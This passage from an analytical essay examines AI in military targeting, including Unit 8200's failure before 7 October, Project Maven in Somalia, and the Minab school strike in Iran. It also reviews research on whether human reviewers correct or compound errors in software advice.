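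Sariel gave a different explanation when he resigned in September 2024. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that his unit had collected and distributed detailed information about Hamas's plans and preparations but had "failed to shatter the basic intelligence and military assumptions" in the unit and among its partners. He acknowledged that the unit had not found out when the attack would start.

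According to Sariel, the information was available but people did not believe what it implied. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since it shifts some of the blame from his own reforms to other agencies. However, he also included his own unit among those who held the mistaken assumptions. If the information did reach other agencies, neither poor translation nor a blocked route to senior officials can be the whole explanation. Fixed beliefs about Hamas seem to have been the more important cause. The former officers who blamed artificial intelligence may be right that it contributed, but their claim needs evidence of particular warnings that would have got through under the old arrangements.

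The two explanations also support each other. Sariel's book compares the new intelligence work to using Google. The answer to almost any question is probably somewhere in the data, and an analyst who cannot find it should assume he asked the wrong question. But people choose questions according to what they think is possible. An analyst who is sure that Hamas does not want a war has little reason to ask how it would cross the border in force.

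Much the same applies to alerts that analysts did not request. One of Sariel's examples of a useful sign is a person who normally sleeps at 11 p.m. but has lately been awake between 1 and 4 a.m. If software had reported this about several hundred Hamas members, analysts who expected an attack would have read it as preparation, while analysts who thought Hamas was deterred could have read it as an exercise. More data of the same kind would not have shown which reading was right.

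A model also could not have learned much from past cases. Sariel himself noted that each war is a singular event and that enemies deliberately try to stop a machine from learning what they will do. Another Israeli, Siman-Tov (2022), repeated Sariel's warning about context in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* a year and a half before the attack, and concluded that machines would not replace people in intelligence decisions for the foreseeable future. People therefore still had to judge Hamas's intentions, and a junior analyst who disagreed with their judgement needed someone senior who would listen.

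## What do American strikes in Somalia and Iran show about missing context?

Project Maven began with image recognition for drone video, which American forces deployed in Somalia in December 2017. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which shows many kinds of intelligence on one screen and helps staff manage target lists. American forces used this larger system in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning of the war, a missile destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. An American analyst had reportedly noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the official target record still listed it as military.

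### From finding vehicles to managing targets

Google, the Pentagon's first technology partner on Maven, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data analytics company Palantir took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, describes two innovations. Contractors trained algorithms on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery to pick out objects in live video. The programme also combined drone, radar, satellite and text feeds in a single display, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

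*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the system can now classify targets, recommend weapons and assemble a strike plan. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Image recognition analyses current camera images, while target management often relies on records that people made years ago. A better detector will not correct an old record unless somebody compares the record with what the detector finds.

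Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does in the system. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Albergotti's sources say it scans and summarizes documents. Military Times says Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. None of these accounts shows that Claude picked out the school.

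Image recognition alone can also lead to an attack that more context might have prevented. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance covered the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and his two friends were driving home from work at an olive press.

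Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not show the commander who was in it. A vehicle on the road near a night raid could easily look like enemy reinforcements.

### Somalia before and after Maven

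Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. The official in charge of integrating Maven told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. The table uses the counts from a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds the resulting deaths per strike.

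| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The Intercept's article on the analysis names factors other than AI, and says that establishing the role of AI is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. However, its headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, implies that Maven is to blame.

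The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The other 19 or so reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in how often strikes harmed civilians could easily have arisen by chance, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

Earlier in 2017, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that strikes there would not harm civilians. Looser rules would be likely to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and the counts show both. Maven could have had the same effects if it found more targets or if commanders trusted its detections too readily. The two-year comparison cannot separate these explanations, particularly as some of the "before" period already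 fell under the new rules.

Some broader evidence supports the rules as an explanation. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the American rules for authorizing strikes and to the amount of civilian harm commanders may accept. It also used Airwars data and could not prove cause and effect, but it covers four countries and several presidencies, so its findings depend less on events around a single date.

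Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is fair. Maven may still have helped, since the toll under the looser rules might have risen even further without it. To find out, a researcher would have to compare strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon has not released the records needed for this comparison.

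The number of civilian deaths is disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamame?"), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says that the US military's command for Africa acknowledges six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia. Airwars estimates up to 170. The Guardian also reported that a single attack on the town of Jamame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. If so, the official total is far too low. But Airwars' figures could also be biased, because local reporting may have improved as strikes became more frequent, which would exaggerate the rise after 2017.

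DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, even as the number of strikes reached a record. This will make later comparisons harder.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base had gone up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field was marked out on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

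People could also have found the school without satellites. According to a Reuters investigation in TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), the school had a website with dozens of photographs of pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

The school was still connected to the IRGC, as one of 59 schools in a network affiliated with the corps. An analyst who traced links between organizations could therefore have correctly associated the building with the IRGC. That association would not make it a military target, just as being on the Taliban's payroll does not make a teacher a fighter.

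The strikes came on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, one of which destroyed the school. It found no other damage within five kilometres over the first three days of the war. This suggests that planners chose the buildings individually, and makes it less likely that a missile meant for the base missed.

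Counts of the dead mostly range from 156 to 182. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports the lowest, the Minab prosecutor's April count of 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers and ten others, including a teacher's unborn child. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children, and a likely total of no more than 168. The Iranian Red Crescent reported 175 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The state media figure for children is probably too high, because the two most detailed counts both give about 120.

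### A note in an unconnected tool

According to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times in March, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the school building as a military target, and officers at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, used the agency's data to create the target coordinates.

Specialists assign such labels years in advance. A former senior defence official, cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that a target in the database may not get another review until someone considers striking it. The DIA had also focused more on Iran's missiles than on its navy, so this site may have received little attention. The label itself is also uncertain. Most reports describe a naval facility, but Newser repeats an account in which the record listed the building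 as a factory.

At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). That tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets, and nobody passed the information to commanders. Other reviews of the building over the following years also left the database unchanged. It is not clear whether the analyst called the building a school or only described alterations to the site, but either would have been a reason to look again.

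Outdated imagery may be only part of the explanation, though reports often blame it. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then, the school already had its own entrances, and its coloured walls had been visible from space for at least a year. If the figure is right, the images were recent enough to raise doubts about the label, but nobody changed it.

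The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. A modern display can make such records quicker to use, but it cannot show a remark stored in a tool it isn't connected to.

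The military had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the war. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) reports that senior commanders approved strikes despite database warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes the warnings as alerts in the target-development software that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. If these accounts are accurate, the alerts worked and people overrode them.

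If warnings about age appear on a large part of a list, staff cannot tell from them which entries are most likely to be wrong. The 2019 note concerned this particular site, so staff could have used it to identify this entry as one of them. A planner who saw the note and the warning together would have had a strong reason to check the building first.

Checking every target would have been a large but feasible job. If an analyst needs two hours to compare a target with recent images and search for it online, a thousand targets would take 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. The United States and Israel also chose when to begin the war, so planners could have done much of this work beforehand.

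It is unclear how much checking took place. Albergotti's sources expected reviewers to have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without older images for comparison, the reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label. American doctrine also provides for optional target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether Central Command requested it.

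### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, and the officer in charge submitted a report to Central Command in April. The Pentagon had not published it by mid-October 2026. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that officials intended to withhold it at least until after the elections on 3 November, although others described it as all but complete. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. Most of what is known about the error therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency.

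The government has also not formally accepted responsibility. In the Associated Press reconstruction *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later told the Senate that an American bomb might have been responsible, according to the Miami Herald. He said he knew of no other incident with civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes, which human rights groups and journalists dispute.

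Secrecy may have kept useful information from other American officers as well as the public. Cohen's sources said that while commanders were still attacking Iran, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what people involved in the strike had told investigators. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this stage. The sources thought the two could have gone ahead together, and an early review might have helped commanders find other old records before using them.

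### People, software and speed

Former officers and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the base was a deliberate target from a list the United States had built over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

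The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a good precedent for this explanation. During the war over Kosovo, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three people. Old data and misplaced trust between agencies led to this mistake long before Maven existed.

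Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, because software could have compared satellite images over time or found the school online. This is plausible, but somebody would have had to ask for the comparison. He says himself that reviewers normally send a target for closer analysis by computer vision only after noticing something odd. An automatic check of every target would be more useful than one that depends on a reviewer's suspicion.

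The DIA had labelled the school building itself as a target, so greater accuracy would only have made the missile more certain to hit it. This is evidence against the view of Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. He had no inside knowledge of the strike.

Critics of the targeting process put more weight on speed. Baker's Guardian commentary accepts that language models did not cause the error. According to Gândul's *AI nu a fost responsabil pentru atacul asupra școlii din Iran*, he argues that speeding up the process removes the delays in which people exercise judgement. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a similar concern that errors become more likely as people get less time for review. It also says the school was added to an AI-generated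 list, but this fits poorly with the stronger evidence that people had labelled the site years earlier.

Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. This makes it harder to clear the software completely. Without the investigators' report, outsiders cannot tell what over-reliance means here. Staff might have let software decide which targets came first, or assumed that any target on the screen had already been checked. Only the first of these failures would implicate the software's ranking.

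The school was most likely hit because analysts had left the wrong label in place for years and the military could now act on many records at once. The Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that commanders chose. A slower campaign might still have hit the school, but it would have left more time for each target. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Cuts to civilian-protection staff may have further weakened checking.

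American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the campaign's first month and had killed the country's supreme leader. But in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively closed, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The systems produce targets efficiently, but somebody still has to judge whether destroying those targets will change what Iran's government does.

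### Why people are harder than buildings

The target in Minab was a place, so the strike cannot show how accurately software identifies members of an armed group. It does show that a military can have the right information and still act on the wrong record. A similar mistake about a person would be harder to detect. A satellite can photograph a new wall or playground at a building, but a man who leaves an armed group may keep the same house, phone and friends. Amanullah, who died in the Takhar strike, had laid down his arms nine years earlier, and his contacts with old comrades would not have revealed that.

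Suppose an interviewer learns that a man has left the Hill Guard, an invented group, and opened a shop. She records this in a system for interview notes, but the membership list is in another database. Software may keep giving him a high score because he still talks to his former comrades.

Connecting the two systems would help only if the note reached the right man's entry. The interviewer might know him by a nickname, while the list identifies him by a SIM card that his brother now uses. An expiry date on the entry could prompt somebody to resolve the mismatch, but commanders in the Iran war reportedly had similar prompts and went ahead without checking.

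## Do human reviewers correct the software's errors?

Armed forces that use target lists usually promise that a person will check each entry before anyone acts on it. The check improves a list only if the reviewer removes more mistakes than she adds. Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1950s, and much of their evidence favours leaving the formula's results unchanged. The military evidence is newer and more limited, and the main experiments use a single task, recognizing aircraft.

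### The case against overruling a formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. Grove and Meehl call them clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, as a parole board does when it reads a prisoner's file and talks about him. In the mechanical method, somebody puts the facts into an equation or another fixed procedure and accepts the result, as a clerk does when adding up points for age and previous convictions.

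Grove and Meehl looked at 136 studies and reported that mechanical prediction almost always did as well as experts or better. The best-known review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* puts the share of studies that favoured the expert at 5 per cent at most, so the count evidently depends on how one defines favouring the expert. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

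One likely reason is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time, whereas an expert may be tired or may give too much weight to a vivid detail. People are generally better at gathering facts than at combining them. This is a serious argument against letting analysts adjust membership scores by instinct. An analyst who sees only the travel and call records that the model has already used, and removes a name because it doesn't feel right, will probably make the list worse.

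The argument is weaker where nobody has been able to test the formula properly. A researcher can usually find out whether a patient relapsed or a prisoner reoffended, and correct the equation. Skynet's developers had only seven known couriers to test their model against. The model may still have been more consistent than an analyst, but it could have repeated the same errors.

### The broken leg

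Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, an equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that the professor has broken his leg. The equation does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data. Anyone sensible would still expect him to stay at home.

The example works because the new fact is reliable, almost decisive and not yet included in the formula. Most reasons for overruling a score are much weaker. Suppose a model lists a man, and 65 per cent of the people on its list belong to the armed group. An analyst then learns something about him that is 20 times as common among listed non-members as among listed members, such as daily appearances at public election rallies. The chance that he is a member falls to about 8 per cent. If the fact is only one and a half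 times as common among non-members, the chance falls to 55 per cent, which gives little reason to treat him differently.

Amanullah's public election campaign in Takhar was a "broken leg", an unusual fact that gives a reviewer good reason to override a score. But people see such exceptions too often, because an analyst who dislikes a score can nearly always find something unusual about the person.

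In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) make a broader philosophical case for human judgement. They argue that an experienced person notices features of a situation that nobody could write down as rules, and that a system may correctly identify enemy fighters but miss reasons not to attack them. If anyone could turn this sensitivity into rules, they say, developers would probably have put it into the software already.

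That last step gives too much credit to the software's owners. The analyst's note about the school site in Minab was already stored on a computer, but not in the target database. Much of what a reviewer can add is ordinary information like this, which takes no special intuition to use.

### When people and software do worse together

A reviewer usually works with the software's answer in front of her rather than competing against it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input, much as in a military review.

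People who had help from software did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. But people and software together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference.

This average covers two opposite results. Where people were better than the software, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the software was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects with the same set-up and equally accurate software:

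| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the software is wrong, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the table well. It is awkward for armies because they are most likely to buy software for tasks at which it outperforms their staff, and human checks did the most harm on tasks of that kind in the experiments.

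Newer software does not seem to have removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, the type that includes language models. People with AI again did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also used AI agents to find papers and extract data, and checked only small samples of the agents' work.

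The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, and only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance. Still, dividing the work this way makes sense for targeting. The director of the agency that helps to run Maven claims that its models detect objects at least as well as people do. If so, an analyst who re-examines every detected vehicle may reduce accuracy, and her time would be better used finding out who is inside, which was the disputed point in the attack near Barisha in Syria.

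Explanations may not help reviewers much. The 2024 review found no significant benefit from showing people the software's reasons or its confidence. The 2026 analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included explanations, but presents this result as exploratory.

Both reviews cover tasks that researchers could score. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on predicting whether killing a particular commander would end ceasefire talks, and one would be hard to design. There is no good evidence that software alone outperforms people on such questions, or that people answer them well.

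### Cadets and aircraft

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five images with feedback, then classified ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden. After their first answer, they usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

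In the study, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge and experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared different people at one time and did not follow anybody through a course. It therefore does not show that a brief introductory course would turn sceptics into over-confident users, though an army might worry about this.

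In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier images, where participants could check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
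| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these trials, including the many in which the AI's advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, so cadets were clearly less prone to automation bias on this task.

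The high rates of rejecting correct advice are probably weak evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer, and the totals suggest that this included people whose first answer was already right. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of roughly 258. They had scored 77 per cent when practising, so most of them presumably kept it because the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

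The comparison group is also a problem. Its members scored 52 per cent in practice on a choice between two answers, which is close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task is unlikely to explain all of it. West Point's teaching on AI may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the comparison group, so the study cannot isolate the effect of their training.

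Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser the researchers described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Relying on the description is sensible if it is true, but in the experiment it had no connection with accuracy, so a careful cadet could be misled. An officer could be misled in the same way by a target database whose entries are wrongly believed to have been checked.

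Identifying aircraft is very different from judging a society. For the easier images, everything a participant needed was on the screen, and each aircraft had one correct label that did not depend on politics. An analyst deciding whether a man on the Taliban's payroll is a fighter or a schoolteacher has no chart of three features to consult. The cadets' results are encouraging for people who check aircraft or vehicles, but they do not show that the same people would recognize a tribal council.

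The experiment also covered only errors in which people follow bad advice, so it could not measure what reviewers do when the software gives no warning. If a program fails to flag a school, a reviewer who waits for alerts may never look at the building.

### Confident wrong answers

People followed wrong advice much more often in a series of experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

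Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those who could consult it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong.

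Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by almost 12 percentage points, although about half of its answers were false. A commander therefore can't assume that a reviewer who sounds sure has checked the software's output.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the researchers' own business school, calls the results "unambiguous". That is fair for the first experiment, but the results on time pressure are less clear. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without. But time pressure did make them less able to find the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's. In the pooled data from all the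 experiments, it cut the share of these cases that ended in a successful correction by about 12 points, to 6.2 per cent. Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure tripled the odds of following the chatbot relative to correcting it, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost no effect to a tenfold increase.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without pay or feedback, but still accepted it in most cases. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, it is unclear which of them mattered.

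The aircraft task may have produced so much less deference because its participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas people with a chatbot could ask it before they had thought about the puzzle. The puzzles were also designed to make a wrong answer attractive, and the 79.8 per cent covers only people who had chosen to ask. None of these experiments varied only whether people answered before seeing advice, so the benefit of answering first is plausible but unproven.

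Reliable software may make reviewers less alert. After seeing 50 good entries in a row, a reviewer may barely look at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### The Persian Gulf and Kabul

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

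The US Navy's investigation suggests that the crew may have misread or misreported the computer's data in the confusion, rather than knowingly overruling it. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending and associated it with an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes to decide and was already fighting Iranian gunboats. In either version, the computer's data was more accurate than the information the crew acted on.

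In the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, people made the opposite mistake and accepted a false lead. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and American forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla and followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The people watching him interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing. An American missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

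The US military at first defended the strike and later called it a tragic mistake. In a review, the Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The review also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch.

In the Kabul case, trained people had hours of video and did not correct the first suspicion about Ahmadi. There is no public evidence that a program picked out his car, so this is not a proven case of automation bias. But human review could fail in a similar way after software gives someone a high membership score, because analysts who believe the score may mistake an aid worker's ordinary errands for a courier's round.

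The Patriot air-defence missile is a clearer case of misplaced reliance on a machine. In 2003, failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Telling an operator to be more sceptical would not have been enough if his unit normally ran the system on automatic.

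### When a reviewer adds value

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the model lacks. Anyone who had followed the election in Takhar would have had such information. In Kabul, a colleague who could telephone Ahmadi's employer would have been more useful than another person watching the video.

A reviewer also needs enough time to use what she knows. In Gaza, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, although Kahn and colleagues think this early reporting was probably wrong. Twenty seconds is enough to notice an obvious mismatch but not to call anyone. The time needed depends on the question, and more time does little good if the reviewer spends it on evidence she has already misread.

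Feedback is harder to provide in war than in an experiment. Suppose two reviewers each remove 200 names from the same list of 1,000, of which 65 per cent are members of the target group. The first chooses no better than chance, so she removes about 130 members and 70 non-members, and the share of members on the remaining list is still about 65 per cent. The second removes 50 members and 150 non-members, which raises the share to 75 per cent. Both may feel equally confident, and their commander can tell which did better only by finding out later who some of the removed people were. Without such checks, reviewers cannot learn which of their reasons for doubting the software are good.

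A reviewer can correct the software's errors only if she is able to reject its output. Wood and Rebera point out that placing a person in the decision process does not guarantee that she can intervene, because she may not understand the system or be able to act in time. Rank and orders can also prevent her from intervening. Participants in the experiments could reject advice freely, with no commander demanding more targets, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers in a real headquarters would correct errors. Kahn and colleagues add that if senior officers write standing procedures instructing staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. An analyst working under such procedures could notice every relevant fact the software missed and still have to pass the name on.

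## Who or what can supply the missing context?

A reviewer who needs to know whether a man on a list is a fighter or a schoolteacher can consult someone who lives near him, a specialist who has studied his district, or software that searches what people have written about the district. Armed forces have tried all three. The table roughly compares these sources.

| Source | Most useful for | Speed | Common failure |
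|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and interpreters | Who people are and how they are related | Minutes, if the staff already has a contact | Fear, hearsay or a grudge |
| Patrols and aid workers | What has changed recently | Hours to days | Nobody passes on the report |
| Social scientists | Why people behave as they do | Weeks to months | There are too few, and people may not speak freely in front of soldiers |
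| Software that searches documents | Facts that somebody has recorded | Seconds to minutes | It finds nothing where nobody has written anything |
| Language model working from memory | General background on a country | Seconds | Old facts and stereotypes |

### The complaint from Kabul

The best-known complaint about missing context came from inside the American military. *Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010), co-written by Major General Michael Flynn when he was the senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, argued that eight years into the war, American intelligence was "only marginally relevant" to the overall strategy. Hundreds of analysts worked at brigade and regional headquarters, but only a tiny fraction studied local government, development or the population. Most of the effort went into finding the people who planted bombs. One operations officer said his task force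 was "no more than fingernail deep" in its understanding of the area.

Officers in the field wanted answers to ordinary questions, such as which bazaars drew the most people and whether a contractor was building the irrigation project the force had paid for. Much of this information already existed in patrol debriefs, minutes of meetings with farmers, opinion polls and translations of local radio. People in the field had typed up terabytes of reports, but battalions had too few analysts to summarize them, and headquarters made little effort to collect information that wasn't about the enemy. For one project ordered by the White House, analysts could barely find enough information to write basic assessments of important districts.

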